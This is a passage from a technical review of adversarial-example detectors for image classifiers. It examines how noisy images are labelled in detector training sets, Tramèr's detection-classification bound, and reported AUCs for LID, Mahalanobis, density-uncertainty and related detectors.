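Ford and colleagues tested this on real networks. They found the noise level at which a classifier misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most test images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246 and PGD found an error at 0.189. They also drew the plane through the clean image, the PGD error and an error caused by noise. Both errors lay in the same connected region and differed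 only in their distance from the clean image. Some other planes looked different, including one in which the two errors had different labels.

MNIST is an exception. A classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks labelled only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues explain that this classifier violates the flat-boundary assumption, apparently by converting the pixels to black or white. A classifier trained to resist attacks can therefore handle noise worse than an ordinary one, at least on simple images.

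A second result in the paper needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier that misclassifies a share μ (below one half) of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified image. For example, if matched noise with σ = 0.049 causes errors on 1% of the copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.115 of an error, although they are about 2.74 from the original image. Even noisy negatives that are classified correctly are therefore often close to errors.

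This is strong evidence about errors, but it does not make every noisy image equivalent to an attack, because most noisy copies stay on the correct side of the boundary. Those that cross it tend to end up only slightly past it. If a flat boundary is 0.115 away, the copies that cross end up 0.017 past it on average, while a perfectly aimed perturbation of norm 2.74 ends up 2.6 past it. A detector could use this difference to recognize strong attacks such as BIM-B, but it would help much less with BIM-A, which stops just over the boundary.

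If the misclassified noisy copies are filtered out and every attack succeeds, labelling images by origin (whether they were attacked) and by effect (whether the prediction changed) gives identical training sets. But the detector can then succeed by tracking changes in the prediction, for example through disagreement between layers, instead of detecting signs of an attack.

The filter also does not prevent the detector from receiving misclassified noisy images in use. Training the classifier on noise reduces their number but does not eliminate them. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers were 94.8% accurate at σ = 0.025 and 90.4% at σ = 0.075, and the noise level that matches FGSM lies between these two. *PixelDefend* argues that robustness to noise depends on the classifier and is not guaranteed by the dataset, and gives the example of a classifier with about 90.6% accuracy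 on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones.

Even if the researcher keeps the misclassified noisy copies, the detector may gain little by separating attacks from other errors. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images, and the classifier misclassifies 20% of the noisy ones. A detector that flags all errors and only errors would be right on 93.3% of the examples and have an AUC of 0.95. A detector can therefore score highly overall without distinguishing attacks from other errors. To find out whether it distinguishes them, a researcher has to report its false-positive rate on misclassified noisy images separately.

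### A limit that applies whatever the training set

Even a well-chosen negative class cannot make robust detection much easier than robust classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it.

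Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects an input. If the system accepts an input, the new classifier uses the system's label. If the system rejects the input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's label for that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search will always find an image that the system accepts, because the original is within range and the system accepts it. Any other image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the system accepts that image, the label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2. The search is too slow for real neural networks, so Tramèr calls the classifier inefficient, but it needs no extra training data.

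This matters because robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, and Tramèr argues that the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data rather than computing power. A claim of robust detection at ε should be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a more robust classifier than any known at the time.

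Feinman and colleagues' detector was one of the 12. Its results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with at least 43% accuracy under attack, compared with 36% for the best existing one. For Ma and colleagues' detector on MNIST, the figures were 99% and 72%. These comparisons assume that results against a few fixed attacks hold for every attack. The most likely explanation for the gaps is that stronger attacks would defeat the detectors, though the comparisons do not prove this.

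Tramèr's construction uses the finished system regardless of how it was trained, so training with noisy negatives does not avoid the problem. Noisy negatives are meant to stop a detector from rejecting noisy images, a different requirement from Tramèr's, since his definition has no penalty for such rejections.

If a noisy image is misclassified and lies within ε of the original, a robust system has to reject it, since any input that the system accepts must get the correct label. Labelling the image as unattacked trains the detector to accept it instead.

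Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an inefficient detector robust at ε. This detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. With ε = 2.74, it would reject at least about half of the noisy copies in the example above, because they lie within 0.115 of an error. A detector can therefore be robust to attacks and still falsely flag a large share of noisy images.

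## Experiments with detectors trained on noisy negatives

Detectors trained on noisy negatives have reached AUCs above 0.99, but AUC varies widely with the attack and the classifier. Papers usually report a single AUC for clean and noisy negatives combined, which can obscure poor performance on the noisy ones.

### Reading a pooled AUC

A pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs against clean and noisy images, weighted by the number of each. With equal numbers, AUCs of 0.95 against clean images and 0.75 against noisy ones give a pooled AUC of 0.85. Readers cannot recover the two AUCs from the pooled one, but they can work out how low each could be. Neither can exceed 1, so if the numbers are equal and the pooled AUC is A, each must be at least 2A − 1. The AUC against noisy images is therefore at least 0.98 if the pooled AUC is 0.99, but it could be as low as 0.70 if the pooled AUC is 0.85, and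 as low as 0.50, which is chance, if the pooled AUC is 0.75.

### Density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' detector uses two features, the density estimate and the uncertainty estimate. They expected an attack to move an image's activations away from those of its true class and towards, but not quite to, those of the wrong class. The density estimate compares the image with training images that have the predicted label, so it should be low for an attacked image. They checked this on a few MNIST digits by recording the density after each step of a BIM attack. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed.

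Density is less useful when the attacked image ends up very close to training images of the wrong class. The uncertainty estimate is meant to catch such images if they are also near a decision boundary. If ŷᵢ is the list of label probabilities from the i-th of the T = 50 runs with random units switched off, and ȳ is the average of these lists, the uncertainty is

U = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ,

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With two labels, U is 0 if every run gives (0.9, 0.1). If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An image that is close to the wrong class's training images but far from any boundary could escape both features.

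Feinman and colleagues then compared each attacked image with the clean and noisy versions of the same image. The table shows how often the attacked image had higher uncertainty or lower density.

| Dataset and attack | Uncertainty higher than clean copy | Uncertainty higher than noisy copy | Density lower than clean copy | Density lower than noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
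| MNIST, BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 74.7% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 83.4% | 83.3% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 4.0% | 3.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 93.5% | 87.4% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
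| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 92.9% | 88.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |

Attacked images were usually harder to tell apart from their noisy copies than from their clean ones. This was true in 14 of 18 comparisons, excluding the uncertainty results for BIM-B, where the usual pattern reverses. The four exceptions were all differences of less than one percentage point. The gap was largest for FGSM on MNIST, where the attacked image was more uncertain than its clean copy in 92.2% of cases but more uncertain than its noisy copy in 79.5%. An evaluation without noisy images would have overstated how well uncertainty distinguishes attacked images from unattacked ones.

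These percentages come from comparing versions of the same image, so they are not AUCs. A detector in use has no original for comparison. When Feinman and colleagues combined the features in a logistic regression and pooled all the attacks, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The combination did better than either feature alone.

The AUC for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was only 72.2%, a weak result that the pooled figures obscure. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, a detector that recognised only whether an image had been disturbed would have scored 75%. Noise was probably not the only difficulty, because in the paired comparisons for this attack the features separated attacked images from clean copies nearly as poorly as from noisy ones.

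The paper mentions only original and attacked images when describing this detector's training, but the released code, *detecting adversarial samples*, also puts noisy images in the negative class, as later groups understood the method to do. The code keeps noisy copies that the classifier mislabels.

This code may not have produced the published AUCs. The paper describes training the detector on attacked versions of the classifier's training images, while the code uses test images and lacks the Carlini-Wagner attack. The code also calculates the AUC on the same examples it used to fit the detector. This would normally inflate the score, but the effect should be tiny here because the regression fits only two weights and a constant to about 24,800 examples on CIFAR-10.

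### Attacks that run far past the boundary

BIM-B has the opposite effect on uncertainty from the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of BIM-B images were more uncertain than their clean copies, compared with at least 74.7% for every other attack. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the attack's fixed number of steps (50 in their version), which probably moves the image well past the boundary. The wrong label then scores so far ahead that the classifier still picks it with half of its units switched off. All 50 runs produce nearly the same output, so the uncertainty is close to zero. An ordinary photograph is often less clear-cut and produces more variation.

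BIM-B images have low uncertainty, so a detector that has learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of attack will rank them as less likely to be attacks than clean images. Ma and colleagues trained an uncertainty-only detector on FGSM and tested it on BIM-B images from CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 2.65%, so reversing its ranking would have given 97.35%, close to the 97.32% they obtained by training on BIM-B itself.

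On MNIST, the uncertainty-only detector had an AUC of 25.5% for BIM-B and 32.4% for FGSM, even when it was trained on the attack it was tested on. A logistic regression with one feature decides whether high or low values of that feature indicate an attack by comparing the two classes' averages. If a minority of attacked images have very high uncertainty, they can raise the average for attacked images above that for unattacked ones, even though most attacked images have low uncertainty. Then, in most pairs of one attacked and one unattacked image, the detector rates the unattacked image as more likely to be attacked.

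Density does not have this problem. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B images had a lower density than their clean copies in 98.8% of cases. The two-feature detector reached an AUC for BIM-B of 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on SVHN.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues replaced density with LID, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^m. If an image has 5 neighbours within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the eightfold (2^3) increase suggests three dimensions. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r, the LID is the limit of rF′(r)/F(r) as r approaches zero. When F(r) is proportional to r^m, this limit is m.

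Ordinary images of one class should lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacked image lies slightly off that surface, and its neighbours tend to come from several classes, so they spread over more dimensions. Density can miss this difference. In Ma and colleagues' example with artificial data, a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their 50 neighbours, but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

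Ma and colleagues also tested the estimates from each of the CIFAR-10 classifier's 26 layers separately against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The estimates began to separate attacked images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and did so most clearly in the softmax layer, which outputs the label probabilities.

In the softmax layer, the plotted LID scores of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and their noisy copies overlapped, while the attacked images scored much higher. This fits the idea that LID rises with attacks but not with noise, but the noise was very faint. The attack's mean L2 norm was 0.37, so noise of the same size changes each pixel value by about 0.37/55.4 = 0.007, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels. Ma and colleagues describe the same overlap for SVHN, where the noise was also faint, but not for MNIST, where the attack's mean norm was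 4.21.

The table compares the original results for density and uncertainty with those Ma and colleagues obtained for the same two features and for LID. Ma and colleagues trained their versions of the density and uncertainty detectors on noisy negatives and tested them on separate images, with equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked examples. They also used a different version of the Carlini-Wagner attack from Feinman and colleagues, who used the L0 version.

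| AUC | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, density and uncertainty (2017) | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, density and uncertainty (2018) | 82.4% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, LID (2018) | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, density and uncertainty (2017) | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, density and uncertainty (2018) | 70.4% | 81.3% | 98.9% | 88.9% | 93.8% |
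| CIFAR-10, LID (2018) | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| SVHN, density and uncertainty (2017) | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| SVHN, density and uncertainty (2018) | 86.9% | 83.6% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| SVHN, LID (2018) | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

LID beat the combination of density and uncertainty in all 15 of the 2018 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 14.5 points. The evidence that it can tell attacked images from noisy ones is stronger for some attacks than for others. Its AUC of 98.94% for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 guarantees at least 97.9% against noisy images, but those images carried very faint noise. The noise matched to FGSM was about seven times as strong, and the AUC of 82.38% guarantees only 64.8% against it. Noise strength cannot explain the whole difference in AUC, because the AUC for BIM-A was also about 82% and its matching noise was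 nearly as faint as that for Carlini-Wagner.

Later groups got very different results from the LID detector on CIFAR-10 than the original paper reported. For Carlini-Wagner, the AUCs in four later papers range from 72.6% to 88.8%, well below the original 98.9%. For FGSM, three of these papers report 93.7% to 99.9%, well above the original 82.4%. In these three papers, FGSM was easier to detect than Carlini-Wagner, the reverse of the original result.

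Several changes could be responsible. Most of the later tests used newer and deeper classifiers, and their attack settings may have differed. Weaker noise would also make FGSM easier to separate from the noisy images. Craighero and colleagues describe their noise only as random and Gaussian, and don't say whether they matched it to each attack. Ma, Wu and colleagues also changed how the detector finds neighbours. They compared each test image with clean training images, because they considered it unfair to use other test images known to be clean, and measured 87.4% for Carlini-Wagner.

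### Later detectors

The detector that Ma, Wu and colleagues proposed has the highest scores in this group. For each layer, it computes 16 numbers, the magnitudes of the Benford-Fourier coefficients for n = 1 to 16. It first subtracts the layer's mean from each activation, then places the resulting value x on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 2πn·log₁₀|x|. The coefficient's magnitude is the distance from the centre of the circle to the average of the points. For n = 1, values of 1 and 10 fall on the same point, so their average lies at distance 1, while values of 1 and 3.16 fall on opposite sides and average to 0. Doubling every activation turns all the points by the same angle, so the magnitudes don't change.

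The detector's AUCs against BIM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and PGD were 96.9% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10, 99.3% to 99.9% on SVHN, and 99.6% to 100% on eight ImageNet classes. The lowest of these implies an AUC of at least 93.8% for telling attacked images from noisy ones. On 365 new photographs of the same eight classes that Ma, Wu and colleagues collected from the web, the AUCs were 99.0% to 99.6%.

They also compared the softmax-layer features of one ImageNet classifier using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The average p-value was at least 0.998 for clean against noisy images, making their features statistically indistinguishable, and 0.000 for clean against BIM images. The noise was probably mild, though, because it almost never changed the classifier's prediction.

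The comparisons with other detectors in this paper are less reliable. Ma, Wu and colleagues ran the density and Mahalanobis detectors without the classifier's 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which those methods normally use. On ImageNet with AlexNet, an early image classifier with few layers, the density and uncertainty detector was right only 34% to 37% of the time. A detector that flagged every image would be right 33.3% of the time, so this one apparently flagged nearly everything. The paper also lists the same four accuracies for its own detector on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, probably by mistake, since another table gives higher values for SVHN.

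Mao and colleagues train a neural network to detect adversarial examples from an image's neighbours instead of applying a formula to them. For each of the 50 nearest neighbours, the network receives the distance to the image, the neighbour's label and its rank. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was above 99.7% for FGSM on all three classifiers tested, and between 82.9% and 97.6% for Carlini-Wagner.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its AUC for Carlini-Wagner attacks was only about 64%, which Mao and colleagues attribute to confusion between the many classes. The Benford-Fourier detector's near-perfect ImageNet scores come from eight classes, so they may not hold on the full dataset.

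Craighero and colleagues combined three detectors because each caught some attacked images that the others missed. One uses LID, one uses the Mahalanobis distance, and one draws a boundary around the activations of ordinary training images and measures how far outside it a new image's activations fall. Each detector produces one score at each of four layers, and a logistic regression combines the 12 scores.

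The combination had the best AUC, or tied for it, in 22 of 24 settings (two classifiers, three datasets and four attacks). Its AUCs were at least 99.7% for FGSM but ranged from 83.1% to 96.2% for DeepFool. Given the lowest DeepFool result, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the AUC against noisy images could be as low as 66.1%.

These experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and all use convolutional image classifiers, so they are not evidence about audio models or models that combine images with text. Mao and colleagues report that attackers who took the detector into account later defeated several detectors of this family, including those based on LID and the Mahalanobis distance.

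### The training set of the Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework* introduced the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for the nearest class. If f is the image's activations in a layer, μ the class average and Σ the covariance of the training activations around their class averages, the squared distance is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to directions in which ordinary images vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 16 to the squared distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.5, but 0.25 if it is 4. A logistic regression combines the distances from several layers. The detector beat LID in 23 of 24 settings and raised the AUC for Carlini-Wagner on one CIFAR-10 classifier from 82.2% to 95.8%.

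The paper's main text describes the training of the logistic regression only as following strategies similar to those of the two earlier groups, and does not mention noisy images. Craighero and colleagues, however, cite the paper as a source for their own set of clean, noisy and attacked images.

The scores also suggest that the sets were alike. Both papers tested the LID and Mahalanobis detectors in the same 24 settings, and 47 of the 48 pairs of AUCs differ by less than one point. Such a close match would be surprising if only one of the negative classes contained noisy images, unless the detectors separated attacks from noisy images as easily as from clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector therefore probably trained on noisy negatives.

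This detector's results also depend heavily on the setup. Ma, Wu and colleagues measured AUCs close to chance for it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and suggested that it may suit only very deep networks. But Mao and colleagues found AUCs of 96.6% for BIM and 97.7% for DeepFool with AlexNet, which is not deep. The near-chance AUCs are more likely due to the withheld training images, which the method needs to estimate the class averages and the covariance.

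### The missing comparison

These papers compare different features on the same kind of training set. None of them trains the same detector with and without noisy images and tests both versions on noise, so the experiments do not measure the benefit of the noisy negatives. A detector with an AUC of 98% against noisy images might have scored just as well without seeing any during training. Measuring the benefit would require training both versions on the same clean and attacked images and reporting their AUCs against clean and noisy images separately.

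The similar results for density and uncertainty in 2017 and 2018 do not fill this gap. The AUCs from the two years differ by at most 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If the 2017 detector was trained without noisy images, as the paper's description implies, then adding them made little difference to these two features. If it was trained with them, as in the released code, the 2018 results only replicate the earlier ones.

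In theory, noisy negatives add nothing if noisy images have exactly the same distribution of features as clean ones. Let t be the ratio of the density of attacked images to that of clean images at some feature value. The ideal score is t/(t + 1) without noisy negatives and t/(t + 2) with as many noisy negatives as clean ones. At t = 3, these scores are 0.75 and 0.60. Both formulas rise with t, so they rank all images in the same order and give the same AUC. The noisy negatives only lower the scores, and lowering the threshold compensates for this.

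The overlapping LID scores and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test are therefore evidence that the features are good, but not that training on noise helps. If noisy negatives help, the benefit should appear where noise changes the features noticeably, as it probably does at the strength that matches FGSM on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues report only the pooled AUC of 82.38% for that case.

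## Experiments that change how noisy images are used or labelled

Apparently no one has published an experiment that removes noisy negatives from a labelled training set and keeps everything else the same. Two studies come close by adding noisy images to a detector's model of normal data. Other researchers have changed the label, either grouping some noisy images with the attacks or giving noise its own class.

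### Adding noisy images to a model of normal data

Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) fitted the same detector twice in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, first on clean MNIST digits and then on both clean and noisy ones. This experiment comes closest to a before-and-after test.

Prabhu and colleagues' detector uses only the image, not the classifier. They place the 784 pixel values end to end and treat them as a time series. The features are the Lyapunov exponents of this series, which measure how fast small differences grow. If two stretches of the series start out almost alike and the exponent is λ, each further pixel multiplies the gap between them by about e^λ, so at λ = 0.1 the gap doubles about every seven pixels. A negative exponent means that the gap shrinks. They found that positive exponents became more common as they added more adversarial perturbation.

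The detector is an isolation forest. Like the detector in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021), it is benign-only, meaning it is fitted without any attacked examples. It cuts the training data at random values of random features until each example is alone, and repeats this many times. Unusual examples tend to be isolated after fewer cuts. With the values 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5, for example, a random first cut between 1 and 5 isolates the 5 more than 92% of the time. The forest flags a new image if few cuts are enough to isolate it.

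Prabhu and colleagues first trained the forest on 200 clean digits. On a test set of 200 other clean digits and 100 images from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it rejected all 100 attacked images and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the clean ones. They then added 100 noisy digits to the training data and refitted the forest. The false-alarm rate fell to 15%, but the forest accepted one attacked image.

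If the test set stayed the same, false alarms fell from 33 to 30. The sampling error of a rate near 16% on 200 images is about 2.6 percentage points, and the forest's random cuts could change the results for a few images even without new data. The second forest also had 50% more training examples. Adding 100 more clean digits might have had the same effect, but the paper doesn't include that control.

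It is also unclear whether the second test set contained noisy images. If it did, the 15% false-alarm rate would be more impressive, because the forest would have classified most of the noisy digits as unattacked too. But Prabhu and colleagues do not report how many noisy digits the first forest flagged, so the two forests still could not be compared on them. They write that the refitted forest could still separate attacked images from random noise with the same spread of norms, but give no figures.

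The attacked images are also a weak sample, because they come from only ten digit images, each altered towards each of the ten labels. Ten of the 100 were therefore "attacked" towards their own correct label and are not adversarial examples. This probably explains why the paper reports at most one miss in its text, but nine accepted images in a plot and a rejection rate of 90% to 91% in a table for the same attack. The nine images are exactly 11 apart in the sequence of 100, which is where the images with an unchanged label would fall. The forest may well have rejected all 90 real attacks, but 90 versions of ten images are much weaker evidence than attacks on 90 different images.

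A later study suggests that the exponents mostly reflect how much of the image has changed. Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, trained a support vector machine on four exponents per image and tested it on twelve attacks. On MNIST, its accuracy fell when an attack changed fewer than half of the pixels. A detector using such features has little basis for telling an attack from random noise that changes as many pixels, however many noisy images it trains on.

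### Retraining the classifier on noise

In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis added matched noise to the MNIST training images and retrained the classifier on them, as well as refitting the detector's model of normal activations. They tested the detector on new attacks against the retrained classifier and on noisy copies of the test images.

Their basic detector compares two estimates of the relative probabilities of the predicted label and the most likely alternative. The first, q, comes from the classifier's output, and the second, p, comes from a model of how normal activations are distributed in each class. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q). If the classifier gives the two labels 0.9 and 0.1 and the activation model gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the score is about 0.01. If the activation model instead gives 0.2 and 0.8, the activations look more like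 the other class, and the score rises to 1.36.

The table gives AUCs for FGSM on MNIST. The "density" row shows results for Feinman and colleagues' density estimate, which Miller and colleagues used for comparison. The method in the last row weights the score by how often the classifier normally confuses the two classes, and takes the highest value from two layers.

| Detector | Clean training and test images | Noisy training and test images | Clean training images, clean and noisy test images |
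|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 97.5% | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| Divergence, kernel model | 97.0% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Divergence, Gaussian mixture | 99.2% | 87.0% | not reported |
| Weighted divergence, two layers | 98.9% | 95.5% | not reported |

The middle column is unusual because its unattacked test images are all noisy, so good performance on clean images cannot hide poor performance on noisy ones. Every detector did worse in this column than on clean images, even after training on noisy images.

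The AUCs in the last column, which pool clean and noisy images, allow a rough estimate of what the noisy training data contributed. If the test set contained equal numbers of each, and the attacked images were the same as in the first column, the density estimate's AUC against noisy images alone was 2 × 78.3 − 97.5, or about 59%. After retraining and refitting on noise, it was 87.5%. For the divergence with a kernel model, the same calculation gives 87% before and 90.5% after. Training on noise therefore seems to have helped the weaker detector a lot and the stronger one only slightly.

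This gain cannot be credited to the detector's training data alone. Usually the classifier stays fixed, so an image has the same activations whether or not the detector trains on noisy negatives. Here, retraining the classifier changed the activations, probably making them less sensitive to noise, and the attacks changed too. To separate these effects, Miller and colleagues would have had to keep the original classifier and refit the model of normal activations on noisy images.

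The detector also has no negative class in the usual sense, because it never trains on attacked images. Noisy images widen the range of activations that it treats as normal. In a two-class detector, they would also change how heavily each feature counts as evidence of an attack.

For JSMA, Miller and colleagues added noise to clean images, changing as many randomly chosen pixels as the attack had and matching the mean and variance of its changes. Their best detector's AUC fell from 98.9% to 93.3% when these noisy images replaced clean ones as the unattacked examples. But a crude detector that only counted white pixels still reached 90.6%, down from 94.7%. JSMA turns dark pixels fully white, while Gaussian noise gives them varying shades, so the noisy images still differed obviously from the attacked ones even though the number of changed pixels and the average size of the change matched.

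### Grouping misclassified noisy images with the attacks

Miller and colleagues also found that their detector flagged unattacked images more often when the classifier got them wrong. In a test with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 8.5% overall but 15.9% on misclassified images. The researchers expected this, since misclassified images may resemble attacked ones.

In *AdvCheck*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) add random noise to clean images until the classifier mislabels them, then train a detector with these images as the positive (adversarial) class. The negative class contains only clean images that the classifier gets right. A misclassified noisy copy that Ma and colleagues would label 0 (unattacked) therefore gets the label 1. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that errors under noise and adversarial examples have the same cause.

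The detector uses what Chen and colleagues call the local gradient, which measures how strongly the score of the predicted label responds to small changes in one layer's output. They found that it could be up to a thousand times larger for misclassified images than for clean ones. For CIFAR-10, they trained the detector on only 10 clean images and 200 misclassified noisy ones. On one of the two classifiers, it detected at least 98% of the images from each of eight attacks without flagging any clean ones.

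One of these eight "attacks" adds uniform random noise until the classifier fails. The detector caught 98.5% of these images, which Chen and colleagues count as a success. If the same images were labelled as unattacked, this would be a false-positive rate of 98.5%.

They also trained four versions of the detector, each on a different kind of positive example. Two used attacks and two used random noise. All four caught more than 97% of attacked images, which is good evidence that the detector responds to the classifier's errors, whatever caused them. The detector also caught up to 97% of ordinary errors, such as misclassified training images and images with simulated bad weather, compared with about 70% for other detectors.

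Chen and colleagues' results do not cover noisy images that the classifier still gets right, which are the main reason for using noisy negatives. They report limiting the noise to an L2 norm of 0.25, which on CIFAR-10 would change each value by about one brightness level out of 256. Random noise this faint should hardly ever cause an error, so they may have measured the norm on a different scale.

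### Giving noise a label of its own

A detector can also give attacked and noisy images separate labels. Jain, Roy and colleagues argue in *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) that an operator could then discard the attacked images and correct the classifier's handling of the noisy ones.

The experiments used classifiers that predict gender from photographs of faces. For CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, each training example consists of five versions of one photograph: the original, one attacked with FGSM, one attacked with PGD, one with Gaussian noise, and one with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The detector is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It starts with the classifier's weights and converts each image into an embedding of 128 numbers.

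In the first stage of training, each of the five groups has a centre among the embeddings. The loss uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points that is zero when both have the same distribution. It has three parts, all of the form

L = α · close − (1 − α) · far,

where "close" is the sum of the distances between groups and their own centres, "far" is a sum of distances to other centres, and α is 0.3. Minimising L pulls each group towards its own centre and pushes it away from the others. The first part separates originals from all modified images, the second separates attacks from noise, and the third separates the two attacks from each other and the two kinds of noise from each other. All three have equal weight. As printed, the third part also pushes one kind of noise away from its own centre, presumably because of a misprint.

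In the second stage, Jain and colleagues freeze the network and add three layers that sort the embeddings into two, three or five classes. The table gives the three-class results on 19,962 CelebA test photographs. Speckle noise, which scales with a pixel's brightness, was not in the training set.

| CelebA | Original | FGSM | PGD | Gaussian | Salt and pepper | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
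| Gender classifier correct | 99.6% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Detector correct | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 91.3% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

The detector misclassified 8.7% of the images with Gaussian noise, but the results do not show how many of these it labelled original and how many attacked. Only the ones labelled attacked would be false alarms, so the false-positive rate on Gaussian noise could be anywhere from zero to 8.7%. On LFW, a smaller set of faces, the detector recognised 99.9% of images with Gaussian noise but only 94.3% of those with salt-and-pepper noise, so neither kind of noise is always harder to recognise.

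Jain and colleagues do not describe matching the strength of the noise to that of the attacks. Their detector may have learned to recognise the texture of each kind of perturbation instead of its effect on the classifier. It also has no information about intent, although they call the noisy class "unintentional". It would probably assign the uniform noise that Chen and colleagues count as an attack to this class.

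### Two labels or three

With two labels, a researcher can group noisy images with either the clean or the attacked ones. Jain and colleagues' two-way detector distinguishes originals from "modified" images, which include noisy ones, although they later describe the second class as adversarial images only. On another set of faces, the detector trained on CelebA flagged 80% of images with Gaussian noise and 98% of those with salt-and-pepper noise. These detections are correct if the second class is "modified", but they would be false alarms for an operator who only wants warning of attacks.

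An ideal detector gives an image the same probability of being attacked whether noisy images are grouped with clean ones or labelled separately, but its decisions can differ. Suppose an image has a 40% chance of being attacked, a 30% chance of being clean and a 30% chance of being noisy. A three-way detector that chooses the most likely class would call this image attacked, while a two-way detector with a 50% threshold would not. A fair comparison of the two detectors would therefore use the same threshold on the probability of an attack.

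The labels can also affect what a simple detector can learn. Suppose a feature is low for clean images, medium for attacked ones and high for noisy ones. A two-way logistic regression has a single threshold on this feature, so it cannot separate the attacked images from both the clean and noisy ones. A three-way version can assign the middle range to the attacked class. A neural network can learn this separation with either set of labels.

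An image that is both noisy and attacked fits two of the three classes. With only two classes, labels based on origin clearly make it a positive, but the usual procedure applies noise and attacks to separate copies, so the training set contains no such images. Jain and colleagues' five groups do not include them either. A label based on effect, as in *AdvCheck*, would depend on whether the classifier still misclassifies the image, since the added noise might undo the attack.

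Making the three classes exclusive could also let attackers hide an attack by adding noise. Suppose a three-way detector gives an attacked image raw scores of 0 for clean, 3 for attacked and 0 for noisy. The softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, gives the image a 91% chance of being attacked. If the attacker adds visible noise that raises only the noise score, to 4, this chance falls to 27%, although the evidence of an attack is as strong as before. Two separate yes-or-no outputs, one for attacks and one for noise, would avoid this, provided the training set included images with both.

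Pedraza and colleagues tested such combinations by applying noise and other processing to both clean and attacked images. For Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, their detector based on Lyapunov exponents remained 100% accurate after one kind of Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 57.7%, where guessing would give about 50%, after histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness levels. They do not make clear whether they refitted the detector for each kind of processing, so accuracy could have fallen because the detector had not been fitted to equalised images or because equalisation removed information that separates clean from attacked images.

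## Tests for false alarms on noisy images in detectors trained without them
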